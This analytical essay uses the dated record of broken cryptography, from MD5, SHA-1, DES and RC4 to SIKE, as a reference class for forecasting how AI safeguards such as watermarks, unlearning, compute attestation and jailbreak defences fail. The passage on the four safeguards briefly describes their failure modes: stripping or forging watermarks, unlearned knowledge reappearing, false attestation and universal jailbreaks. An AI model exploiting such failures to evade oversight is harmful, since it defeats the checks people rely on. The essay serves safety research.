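# Forecasting the failure of AI safeguards from the record of broken cryptography

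## Broken codes and AI safeguards: the terms of the comparison

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret, show who wrote them, and reveal whether anyone has altered them. Its schemes sometimes fail, and because researchers publish their attacks with dates and the resources they required, the field has about half a century of records on how a protection weakens, when an attacker can first exploit the weakness, and when users stop relying on the protection.

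An AI safeguard is a technical measure that developers or governments use to prevent, detect or prove something about the use of an AI system. Most safeguards are a few years old and have little track record, but people already have to decide how much to rely on them. One approach is to use the cryptographic record as a reference class and ask what later happened to schemes of a given age with given published flaws.

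### Keys, ciphers, signatures and hashes

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone who holds a secret key, a string of zeros and ones, can read it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptographic standards in the United States, compares a key to the combination of a safe in its draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), because the strength of a safe no longer matters once a thief has the combination. The method, or algorithm, is usually public, so codebreakers normally lack only the key. The Rutgers University course text *Computer Security/Lecture Notes* calls this Kerckhoffs's principle and lists it as a core assumption of the field.

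In a symmetric cipher, the same key scrambles and unscrambles a message, so both parties must share it in advance. Public-key schemes use a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key, but the private key stays with its owner, and it should be impractical to work out the private key from the public one. Most of the internet uses two families of public-key schemes, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

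A digital signature also relies on a key pair. The owner signs a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature is evidence that the owner signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. Breaking a signature scheme means being able to forge signatures.

A hash function needs no key. It turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, compares this output to a fingerprint. Changing the smallest detail of the input changes the output completely. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find an input that matches a given output, or to find any two inputs that share an output (a collision). Collisions matter because signing software normally signs the hash of a document rather than the document itself. An attacker who can prepare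 two documents with the same hash can get a signature on the innocent one and attach it to the other.

### What "n bits of security" means

The baseline attack on a cipher is to try every key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search. Cryptographers say that any scheme has a security level of n bits if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n operations.

Suppose one machine tests a trillion keys a second, and a rich adversary owns a million such machines. A search through every key then takes this long:

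| Security level | Keys to try | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^19 years | 1.1 × 10^13 years |

(On average the key turns up halfway through, so the expected times are half of these.) The last figure is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher from 1977, was 56 bits, and the shortest key of its successor, AES, is 128 bits. *Hash functions* (Mironov, 2005), a survey from Microsoft Research, still described 80 bits as acceptable for most applications.

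A scheme's security level depends on the best known attack, and the key length sets only an upper limit. The best known attacks on public-key schemes are much faster than trying every key, so these schemes need longer keys to reach the same level. NIST rates both a 3,072-bit RSA key and a 256-bit elliptic-curve key at 128 bits of security.

Because of the birthday paradox, a hash function's security against collisions, in bits, is at most about half its output length. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, enough to make a shared birthday slightly more likely than not. By the same reasoning, Mironov explains, an attacker has an even chance of finding a collision in an n-bit hash after about 1.2 × 2^(n/2) attempts, however good the design. SHA-1, which has a 160-bit output, could therefore never offer more than about 80 bits of security against collisions.

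A single number of bits is a crude summary of security, and NIST now concedes that advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers cast doubt on it. The agency uses five categories for newer schemes, each of which compares the attacker's task with a reference task, such as searching for a 128-bit AES key. But bits remain the usual measure in the older record.

A user's security depends on the security margin, which is the gap between the work the best known attack needs and the work an adversary can do. The million machines above can try about 2^85 keys in a year. Against an adversary with those machines, a 128-bit cipher has a margin of about 43 bits and an 80-bit cipher has none.

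### Why cryptographers say "broken" so early

Cryptographers call a cipher broken when someone finds an attack that takes less work than trying every key, even if nobody could carry it out. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2000), Schneier gives the example of a cipher for which trying every key would take 2^128 encryptions, and counts an attack that takes 2^110 as a break. That attack would take 41 million years on the million machines above. Schneier adds that a break may also require more data or storage than anyone could assemble. The same convention applies to hash functions. Mironov calls a hash function's security ideal when the best known attacks on it are those that work on every hash function. He notes that specialists call it broken once anyone shows that it falls short of that standard, even if it is still secure enough for some uses.

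The convention is strict for good reasons. An attack at 2^110 shows that the designers misunderstood their own scheme, and it gives other researchers a place to start. It also removes 18 of the 43 bits of margin in a single publication. Attacks then tend to improve. According to Schneier, most breaks begin against a simplified version of a cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling, and reach the full version later, sometimes after years.

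Another reason is that a secret may need to be kept for longer than its cipher stays secure. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once the cipher is broken. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. He is not worried about who might read an online shopping history that far ahead. How early an alarm is worth raising therefore depends on how long the protection has to last.

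The convention regularly misleads outsiders. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, December 2026) twice reminds readers that a "broken" algorithm is one weaker than expected, and that live systems may be in no danger. Valerie Aurora's chart *Lifetimes of popular cryptographic hashes* puts the stage "broken" before the stage "collision found". In a partly satirical companion table, when a serious weakness appears, experts consider a full break inevitable and programmers should start to migrate, while laypeople point out that nobody has found a collision. The laypeople are right at that point, but they fail to anticipate the full break that followed for some of the functions on the chart.

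### Three dates and two intervals

Recording three dates for each scheme makes this history countable. The theoretical break is the first attack that requires less work than the designers claimed any attack would need, but still too much to carry out. The practical break is the first attack that someone has carried out, or that a real adversary would have the resources to carry out. Withdrawal is the end of permitted or actual use. Deprecation, the official advice to stop using a scheme, is a separate event that comes before withdrawal.

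The warning interval is the time from a theoretical break to a practical one, when users know of a flaw and can still replace the scheme without rushing. SHA-1 had a long warning interval of about twelve years. The exposure interval is the time from the practical break to withdrawal, when people still rely on a scheme that an attacker can defeat.

All three dates are less precise than they sound. The date of the theoretical break depends on what counts as a break, and two careful historians could place the same scheme's first break years apart. Schneier counts a "certificational weakness", meaning evidence that a cipher does not perform as advertised, as a kind of break, whereas Mironov uses the phrase for lesser defects that cast doubt on a design without breaking it.

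The practical break poses a different problem, because the public record includes only the attacks that someone chose to publish. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. Intelligence agencies have presumably had others since. The recorded date of each practical break is therefore the latest possible date, and real warning intervals may have been shorter than the published ones.

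Withdrawal comes in stages. NIST's rules no longer allow Triple DES, a cipher that applies DES three times, to be used to encrypt new data, but they still allow it to be used to decrypt old data. Withdrawal can also come before a practical break. If an authority acts on a theoretical break alone, the exposure interval is zero or negative, which is the outcome everyone should want. Soghoian reports that NIST plans to bring forward its deprecation dates in December 2026. This is a move in that direction, since nobody had published a practical break of the algorithms concerned. The warning interval can also be zero, when the first published attack on a scheme is already practical.

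### Four AI safeguards

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in AI output that lets a detector recognise the output's origin. Developers offer it to readers, online platforms and courts as a way to tell machine-made text or images from human work. It fails if someone can remove the signal while keeping the content, or plant it in material the model did not produce.

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. This assurance is for the public when the knowledge is dangerous, and for authors or private individuals when the knowledge is their data. Unlearning fails when clever questioning or a little further training makes the knowledge reappear.

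Compute attestation is signed or otherwise checkable evidence of what a piece of hardware is running or has run. A regulator, a treaty partner or a cloud customer could use it to confirm that a data centre is doing what its operator declares. It has failed when false evidence passes every check, allowing an undeclared training run to go ahead.

Jailbreak defences are the training, filters and monitors that keep a model from helping with requests its developer meant it to refuse. Developers cite them to assure governments and the public that a widely available model will not help with tasks such as building a weapon. An input that gets past these defences is a jailbreak, and the worst case is a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests.

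Fitting these four to the three dates takes some care. A theoretical break is defined as contradicting a security claim, and a cipher's designers make such a claim when they state how many operations an attack should take. AI developers more often report how a safeguard fared against the attacks they tried, which doesn't establish a minimum effort for the next attack. Kerckhoffs's principle carries over more easily. Its counterpart is the adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. A safeguard that has faced only attackers who don't know how it works has not yet had the test that every serious cipher gets.

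Compute attestation is the closest of the four safeguards to cryptography because it relies on digital signatures, and a break in those would also break attestation. A developer can patch or retire a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. In this respect, an open-weight model resembles encrypted traffic that an adversary has already stored.

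### The forecasting question

Given a safeguard's age and the weaknesses already published, how long will it hold, and how long will people rely on it afterwards?

The first half is a conditional probability. Let T be the age at which a practical break arrives, a the safeguard's present age, and w its published weaknesses. The forecast is then P(T > a + s | T > a, w), the chance that the safeguard lasts another s years given that it has lasted this long with these known flaws. Ten years of survival is evidence of strength if the safeguard was heavily attacked but very weak evidence if it was neglected, and a theoretical break in year nine can outweigh the record in either case. The second half is the length of the exposure interval, which depends much less on mathematics than on how many systems contain the scheme, who pays to replace it, and whether anyone has the authority to set a deadline.

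The past is a guide only if attackers keep working at roughly their past pace, and that now looks doubtful. In December 2026, three US agencies reported in the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026) that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat to it.

Forecasting the failure of AI safeguards requires evidence and methods from several fields. Cryptanalysis and the notices of standards bodies supply the dates for broken codes. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medicine and engineering use for times to death or failure, provides a method for reasoning from those dates. Evidence on watermarks, unlearning and jailbreaks comes from machine-learning security research, and evidence on attestation comes from hardware security. The literature on technology migration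 and contingency planning covers what happens after a failure. Researchers in these fields measure failure in different units, including operations, success rates, the price of laboratory equipment and years in service, so the comparison requires some conversion between them.

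## Slow decline: MD5, SHA-1, DES and RC4 from first flaw to withdrawal

The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 and the symmetric ciphers DES and RC4 were each a default choice for a decade or more, and public attacks on each improved over many years.

An attack gets cheaper when better mathematics cuts the number of operations it needs or better hardware cuts the price of each operation. Hardware accounts for nearly all the weakening of DES, and mathematics for nearly all the weakening of MD5 and RC4. Both contributed to the decline of SHA-1, and the researchers who attacked it published enough figures to separate the two effects.

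### MD5: from partial collisions to Blast-RADIUS

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992 to replace his own MD4, which had shown serious weaknesses within two years. MD5's output is 128 bits long, so a birthday search should find a collision after about 2^64 attempts, which was more than anyone could compute at the time.

The first attacks on MD5 targeted its "compression function", which mixes each block of a message into a 128-bit running state. The standard fixes the starting value of that state. Mironov lists a 1993 attack by den Boer and Bosselaers that made the compression function collide in about 2^16 operations, but only from different starting states. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin produced a collision from a single shared state in about 2^34 operations, but he had to choose that state himself. Neither attack produced a collision in full MD5, but both undermined the argument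 for trusting it, because the design relied on a proof that the whole function resists collisions if the compression function does. Software companies continued to adopt MD5 after these results.

In 2004 the MD5CRK project was searching for an MD5 collision by brute force. It stopped early because a team led by Xiaoyun Wang had found collisions by cryptanalysis (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, *The first collision for full SHA-1*, 2017). Mironov puts Wang's attack at 2^39 operations, about 34 million times fewer than a birthday search. One core of a modern server can run the attack in under a day. Later improvements reduced this to about 2^16 operations, which a phone can do easily.

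The colliding inputs were gibberish, which gave some engineers false reassurance. Mironov explains that MD5 processes its input block by block, so an attacker can hide the gibberish inside a long, sensible document. By 2005 Daum and Lucks had produced two valid PostScript files with the same MD5 hash.

In 2008 researchers used a stronger attack, the chosen-prefix collision, against web certificates. In such a collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as two different names, and computes endings that give the two messages the same hash. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers accept it if a recognised certification authority has signed it. With about 2^49 operations on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, the researchers forged a certificate that made them an authority, able in principle to vouch for any website.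 According to Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*, engineers at VeriSign, the certificate company, had wrongly believed that collisions alone did not threaten their system.

The first known malicious use of an MD5 collision came to light in May 2012. Flame, espionage malware found in the Middle East and linked to state actors, infected Windows machines by posing as a Windows update with a forged signature. Analysts can detect a collision attack from just one of the two colliding messages, and Stevens and colleagues report that this technique traced the forgery to a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that was then secret. Someone had developed the mathematics for that attack independently of the published work. This is direct evidence that an attack can exist before the published record shows it.

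MD5 was still protecting network logins in 2024. RADIUS, a protocol from the 1990s, lets routers and other network equipment ask a central server whether to admit a user, and it authenticates the server's answer with a construction built on MD5. *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* (Goldberg, Haller, Heninger and colleagues, 2024) described an attack called Blast-RADIUS that lets someone positioned between the equipment and the server turn a refusal into an acceptance. The attacker has to compute a chosen-prefix collision within minutes, while the login is still pending. The paper appeared 20 years after Wang's collisions and 28 years after Dobbertin's.

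### SHA-1: twelve years between the paper and the collision

SHA-1 had a longer output than MD5 and came from the NSA, which published the first version in 1993 and changed it in 1995, citing a weakness it declined to describe.

In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu circulated an attack on SHA-1 that took 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than a birthday search. In the *February 2005 Archives* of his blog, Schneier (2005) estimated its cost from that of a machine built in 1998 to search for DES keys. He concluded that $25 million to $38 million of similar hardware, brought up to date, could carry out the attack in 56 hours. That estimate looks too low, because he assumed that the 1998 machine could try all 2^56 DES keys in 56 hours. At its published speed, it would have tried only a quarter of them. Correcting for this raises the estimate to roughly $100 million to $150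 million.

Later that year Wang's team lowered the estimate to 2^63 operations. Nobody produced a collision for full SHA-1 for another twelve years, but published attacks on shortened versions got closer to its 80 steps. Cryptanalysts found collisions for 64 steps with 2^35 operations, 70 steps with 2^44, 73 with 2^50.7 and 75 with 2^57.7.

| Date | Result | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Birthday search | 2^80 | Out of reach |
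| February 2005 | First attack, on paper | 2^69 | About $100–150 million for a machine (Schneier's estimate, corrected) |
| Late 2005 | Improved attack, on paper | 2^63 | No estimate |
| 2012 | Estimate for a newer attack | 2^60 | $2.77 million |
| 2015 | Projection from a collision in the compression function | No figure | $75,000–120,000 |
| 2017 | First public collision | 2^63.1 | $110,000–560,000 |
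| 2020 | Cheaper collision (estimate) | 2^61.2 | $11,000 |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 | $45,000 |

The operation counts are not strictly comparable. Cryptanalysts calculate them by dividing the time an attack takes by the time the same chip takes to compute one hash. Graphics chips compute hashes much more cheaply but run the complicated attack code less efficiently, so an attack run on them can have a higher count yet cost less money. Stevens and colleagues warn that a figure like 2^64.7 is much less precise than it looks.

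In 2015, Stevens and two colleagues estimated that a full SHA-1 collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. They based the estimate on a collision they had found in SHA-1's compression function, which took 64 graphics chips about ten days. The industry forum that sets rules for web certificates was then considering a proposal to let authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for longer. The estimate immediately led the proposal's backers to withdraw it.

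In February 2017, Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the SHA-1 collision, two PDF files with different visible contents but the same hash. The computation took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-chip time, spread across Google's data centres. The more expensive of its two phases would have cost $560,000 to run at Amazon's list prices, or $110,000 for someone willing to wait for spare capacity.

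Three years later Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, reported the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. They paid $75,000 to rent 900 gaming graphics cards for two months and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000. They used the collision to make two PGP email encryption keys, one in a victim's name and one in the attacker's. A third party's signature on the attacker's key was also valid for the key in the victim's name.

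NIST began withdrawing SHA-1 early, but the process will take a quarter of a century. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and said that they must use its successors, the SHA-2 family, after 2010. But NIST only deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011 and, by Leurent and Peyrin's account, did not forbid it until the end of 2013. Other uses continued, and in December 2022 NIST announced that it would end the use of SHA-1 to protect new data of any kind by 31 December 2030. NIST's draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) lists SHA-1 as deprecated until then, which means that agencies may still use it if they accept the risk.

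### How much was mathematics and how much was hardware

The 2017 and 2020 attacks are the most directly comparable, because both teams measured them on the same graphics card, the Nvidia GTX 970. Mathematics and better programming cut the expected work from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 operations, a factor of about 11.

The total fall in price was larger. The 2017 team was lucky to find its collision with about 2.5 times less work than expected, so a typical run at the cheapest rates would have cost around $275,000 rather than $110,000. By 2020 the typical cost was $11,000, a 25-fold drop. Dividing out the factor of 11 from better mathematics leaves a factor of a little over 2 for cheaper computing. If the 2017 cost is based on Amazon's list prices instead, cheaper computing accounts for another factor of 11, as much as the mathematics. Much of that saving came from choosing a cheaper supplier, since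 Leurent and Peyrin rented consumer cards from a small firm.

The split is rougher over SHA-1's whole life. The table below counts the bits that each cause removed from the attacker's task, assuming that computing power per dollar doubled every eighteen months, the usual reading of Moore's law. The last attack figure is the 61 bits of work that the 2017 attack takes on ordinary processors, minus the 3.5 bits gained by 2020.

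| Period | Best attack, start to end | Bits from mathematics | Bits from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to early 2005 | 2^80 to 2^69 | 11 | 6.7 |
| 2005 to 2013 | 2^69 to 2^61 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2013 to 2020 | 2^61 to about 2^57.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Whole period | 2^80 to about 2^57.5 | 22.5 | 16.7 |

On this count, mathematical advances account for a little under three-fifths of the progress toward a practical SHA-1 collision. At Leurent and Peyrin's rental prices, a plain birthday search would still have cost about $3.8 billion in 2020, so hardware gains alone would have left SHA-1 safe from nearly everyone. Hardware improves at a fairly steady pace that people can plan around, but there was no mathematical progress against the full function for ten years. Then one paper took 11 bits off the work of finding a collision, and another 6 came off within the year.

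In October 2012, Schneier's *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* reprinted a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel of what a collision would cost if hardware improved but the attack still took 2^60 operations. Walker estimated $2.77 million for 2012, $700,000 for 2015, $173,000 for 2018 and $43,000 for 2021. The 2018 estimate is close to what the 2017 collision cost. The 2021 estimate is about four times too high, and Walker had said that new cryptanalysis would lower the cost further.

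The close match was partly luck. Walker assumed that one hash takes 2^14 processor cycles, but Stevens and colleagues measured speeds equivalent to about 2^8 cycles per hash. A reader pointed out under the post that Walker's rental price was for a much smaller server, an error in the opposite direction. These two large errors partly cancelled out, so the forecast is weak evidence that anyone can predict the price of an attack to within a factor of two.

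### DES: a key that was short from the start

DES was disputed from the start because critics said its 56-bit key was too short. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), as NIST was then called, published IBM's design for comment in March 1975 and held two workshops on it in 1976. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short official history, dates the final standard to 23 November 1977, although citations of the standard itself usually give January. One of the workshops addressed the key length, and NBS reported that participants tried to design a machine to recover DES keys. Whether DES was safe depended largely on whether one believed a forecast they heard there, that the number of gates on a logic chip would grow from about 3,000 in 1975 to about 250,000 in 1981.

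The security researcher Richard Clayton notes that in 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, published a design for a $20 million machine that would recover one DES key a day. A large intelligence agency could have paid for that, so a few governments may have been able to break DES in practice from the year it became a standard. No public evidence shows that anyone built the machine then.

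The price of searching for a DES key fell as chips improved. A $1 million machine designed in the mid-1980s would have needed at most four weeks per key. Another $1 million machine, designed by the early 1990s, would have needed three and a half hours on average and seven at most. The maximum search time fell nearly a hundredfold in about a decade, not far from what Moore's law would give.

Practical attacks on DES relied almost entirely on brute force rather than mathematics. In 1992 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the first attack on full DES that was faster than trying every key, but it required the victim to encrypt 2^47 blocks of text chosen by the attacker.

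In 1997 volunteers pooled thousands of ordinary computers over the internet and found a DES key in about three months. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two companies built a machine for the task. According to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, it tested 90 billion keys a second and won a $10,000 prize. Schneier writes that the machine cost $250,000, that copies would cost $50,000 to $75,000, and that it found the key in 56 hours. At that speed it had searched about a quarter of the keys by then, and a full search would have taken nine days. A mid-sized company could now afford a key search that only a government could have paid for in 1977.

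In the foreword to a book about the machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that none of this would matter much, because too many people had bought DES equipment and would persuade themselves for decades that it was good enough. NIST moved somewhat faster, warning in 1999 that it could no longer support DES for many applications, approving its replacement, AES, in 2001, and withdrawing DES on 19 May 2005.

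The Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005) summarises the public comments on the withdrawal, which partly support Diffie's view. Of fifteen respondents, seven supported withdrawal, five accepted that DES was inadequate but worried about the transition, and three objected because of the money already invested. The notice does not report any of the objectors disputing that DES was weak. One commenter pointed to broadcasters and film companies, which relied on DES to protect digital television and prevent copying. NIST replied that private firms could keep using the specification, which would be marked as inadequate for government information.

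DES also remained in use as part of Triple DES, which offered about 112 bits of security and let manufacturers reuse existing DES circuits. NIST describes Triple DES as an interim replacement, but the agency was already directing DES users to it in 1999 and let them encrypt new data with it until the end of 2023.

Triple DES fixed the known weakness of DES, its short key, but kept its 64-bit block. Because of the birthday paradox, repeated ciphertext blocks become likely after about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes, under one key. This limit hardly mattered when networks were slow, but in 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used it in an attack called Sweet32 to recover a login cookie from several hundred gigabytes of web traffic. According to TechTarget's *What is Triple DES and why is it disallowed?*, NIST deprecated Triple DES in 2018.

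### RC4: biases that added up

RC4 is a stream cipher. It generates a long sequence of bytes from a secret key, and the sender combines that sequence with the message one byte at a time. The scheme is safe only if the sequence looks random, with each of the 256 possible byte values equally likely at every position. Rivest designed RC4 in 1987, and his company kept it secret until someone posted the code on a mailing list in 1994. It was short and very fast, and it was used in web encryption and wireless networking.

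Once RC4's code was public, researchers began finding patterns in its output. In 1997 Jovan Golić showed that an observer could distinguish the output from random data after roughly 2^40 bytes. Scott Fluhrer and David McGrew reduced that to about 2^31 bytes in 2000. In 2001 Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found that the second byte is zero twice as often as it should be, a bias that can be detected in a few hundred samples under different keys. None of these findings revealed a key, but if a sender encrypts the same secret many times, an observer can combine the small amounts of information that each bias reveals about it.

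WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, was part of the 1997 wireless standard and failed first. It made a new RC4 key for each packet by putting a 24-bit number, sent in the open, in front of a fixed secret. *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* (Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir, 2001) showed that keys related in this way expose the secret part. Within weeks, Adam Stubblefield and two colleagues recovered the key of a working network just by listening to several million packets. By 2007, Erik Tews and colleagues could recover a key half the time from 40,000 packets, which they could collect in under a minute. Nearly all of the improvement came from extracting more information from each packet, and very little from faster computers.

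WPA, the Wi-Fi industry's first repair for WEP, kept RC4 but changed how it generated keys, because the chips in existing equipment could not run another cipher. An AES-based replacement followed in 2004. The payment card industry let shops use WEP until 30 June 2010, nearly nine years after the break.

The WEP attack did not apply to TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, because TLS scrambles its keys thoroughly before RC4 uses them. Many people therefore concluded that RC4 was safe when used properly. It gained users after 2011, when security advisers recommended it to avoid an unrelated attack on other TLS ciphers. By early 2013 it protected about half of all TLS traffic.

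That year *On the Security of RC4 in TLS*, by Nadhem AlFardan and colleagues, described an attack that combines the accumulated biases to recover a secret after a browser has sent it on the order of a billion times. In February 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, banned RC4 from the protocol. A few months later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens recovered a login cookie in about 75 hours. The major browsers dropped RC4 during 2016.

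### Why withdrawal comes so late

Many organisations won't replace an algorithm until they see it broken in practice. Stevens and colleagues say that a key reason industry kept SHA-1 was that an actual collision had seemed impractical for eleven years. Replacing an algorithm costs users money, and whoever must approve the spending can always point out that nothing has happened yet. The 2015 estimate of the price of a collision persuaded people who had been unmoved by a decade of theory.

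Some equipment, such as a television decoder with a DES chip or an early wireless card, runs its algorithm in hardware and can only be upgraded by replacing the device. Stevens and colleagues report that up to 10% of credit card payment systems still depended on SHA-1 certificates in 2017. Some certification authorities withdrew old certificates from the browsers' programme so that they could keep issuing SHA-1 certificates to such customers without being bound by the CA/Browser Forum's rules.

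Software is easier to change but often keeps old defaults. GnuPG, the main free version of PGP, released its modern branch in 2006. The Linux distribution Fedora still installed the older branch by default in October 2018, and that branch used SHA-1 to certify identities. Leurent and Peyrin found that about 1% of the identity certifications users issued in 2019 relied on SHA-1. They also found SHA-1 in the signatures of 18% of top-level internet domains and in connections to about 17% of servers running SSH, a protocol for remote logins.

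People also have a reason to delay replacing an algorithm when only some of its uses are broken. Collision attacks made SHA-1 unsafe for signatures, but they don't let anyone work backwards from a hash to its input. The Electric Coin Company survey found that among widely studied hash functions, only Snefru had ever failed in that way. NIST therefore let agencies keep using SHA-1 for jobs such as checking messages with a shared secret key. Each exception was reasonable, but together they kept SHA-1 installed almost everywhere.

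An algorithm that software supports but doesn't normally use can still do harm. When two computers connect, they usually exchange lists of the algorithms they support and agree on one. An attacker who controls the connection may be able to make them choose the weakest algorithm they share. Leurent and Peyrin stress that such attacks are possible as long as the software supports SHA-1, even if it never chooses SHA-1 in normal use. A company that installs a new algorithm but keeps the old one for a few customers with outdated software therefore leaves everyone exposed. The attacker has to produce a collision while the connection is being set up, usually within seconds. In 2020 this time limit kept SHA-1 handshakes safe in practice. A similar limit gave RADIUS some protection until MD5 collisions could be computed fast enough.

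Older versions of TLS hashed the handshake with both MD5 and SHA-1, in the hope that an attacker would have to break each separately. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that this adds very little security. Someone who can find SHA-1 collisions can build so many messages with the same SHA-1 hash that two of them will also share an MD5 hash. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that breaking the pair would cost $720,000, about 16 times as much as the chosen-prefix attack on SHA-1 alone.

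Old data is the last obstacle to removing a withdrawn algorithm, since archives still need it to decrypt files and verify signatures made years ago. Barker and Roginsky call this "legacy use" and say that software should by default trust such data no more than unprotected data. Encrypted files may already have leaked, even if their owner never opens them again, and someone can forge a signature today and backdate it to a year when the algorithm was still sound.

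RC4 left the web quickly by comparison. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers and update them automatically, so a few decisions removed the cipher for most people. WEP also used RC4, but its users had to replace physical equipment, which took them nearly nine years.

### The dates side by side

Several entries in the table below required a judgment about what to count. MD5's warning interval is zero because its first true break, Wang's in 2004, was already practical. Counting from Dobbertin's attack on the compression function gives eight years. For DES, the strict theoretical break is the 1992 attack, but the useful warning was the 1977 cost estimate, because brute force eventually succeeded. The table dates the practical break of DES to the 1998 machine. SHA-1 has two withdrawals. The ban on new federal signatures came three years before the first collision, so the exposure interval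 for that use was negative. RC4 has a row for each of its main uses.

| Scheme | Theoretical break | Practical break | Withdrawal | Warning interval | Exposure interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 2004 (component: 1996) | 2004 | Incomplete; still in RADIUS in 2024 | None (8 years from 1996) | Over 20 years |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | End of 2013 for new federal signatures; end of 2030 for all new protection | 12 years | −3 years for federal signatures; about 14 years overall |
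| DES | 1992 (costed search machine: 1977) | 1998 | 2005 | 6 years (21 from 1977) | 7 years |
| RC4 in WEP | 2001 | 2001 | 2010, for card payments | Weeks | 9 years |
| RC4 in TLS | 1997 | 2015 | 2015 in the standard; 2016 in browsers | 18 years | About a year or less |

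## Sudden failure and how many schemes survive

MD5, SHA-1, DES and RC4 weakened over years in the published literature, but other schemes have gone from no known weakness to complete failure in a few days. Two clear cases come from the search for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so in 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements. In 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions for anyone to attack.

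### SIKE: eleven quiet years and one bad weekend

SIKE, one of the 69, let two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. It was based on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes the protocol as a pair of walks on a network. Each point of the network is an elliptic curve, and each link is an isogeny, a map that turns one curve into another. Alice and Bob each take a secret walk from a public starting point and publish only where they end up. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's end point, and they arrive at the same place, which serves as their key. An eavesdropper sees the published end points, but the network is far too large to search for the routes.

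For the two walks to meet, Alice and Bob must each also publish where their secret walk sends certain fixed points on the starting curve. The attack relied on this extra information.

SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's process on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in 62 minutes on a single processor core. The attack uses Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about surfaces built from pairs of elliptic curves. With the theorem and the extra information, an attacker can check a guess about a small part of the secret walk without knowing the rest.

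Bob's key in the smallest version of SIKE has 137 base-3 digits, so there are about 2^217 possible keys. Checking the key piece by piece takes only about 300 tests, according to a formula in Sutherland's lecture slides, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022). The largest version was supposed to be more than 2^100 times harder to break than the smallest, but Sutherland gives its breaking time as about 20 hours. SIKE's users therefore could not delay a break by switching to a longer key, as users of a slowly weakening scheme often can.

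The earlier estimates gave no hint of this. In *The Case for SIKE* (2021), Craig Costello defended the protocol on its tenth anniversary. He belonged to the SIKE team and admitted to a strong bias, but the record he described was impressive. Discrete logarithms, factoring, McEliece's code-based scheme and the lattice scheme NTRU had all lost security to better attacks within about ten years of their invention, while the problem behind SIKE had lost none. Estimates of its difficulty had even risen, because the best known attack turned out to need more memory than exists on the planet, and the team had shortened the keys in response. Costello argued that confidence in a problem should depend on how long the best attack on it has gone without improvement, and by that measure SIKE was ahead of all its rivals.

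The estimates were careful calculations of how much computation a generic search would take. Even with more refinement, they could not have covered attacks of a different kind.

The extra published points had always been a concern, according to Sutherland, but nobody knew how to convert that concern into a number of bits of security. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) lists two earlier attacks on variants or misuses of the protocol. The first worked against anyone who reused a key without checking the other party's messages, and the second worked when one secret walk was much longer than the other. Two researchers who tried to extend the second attack to SIKE's real parameters thought this was extremely unlikely to succeed, and Costello counted their failure as evidence for SIKE's security.

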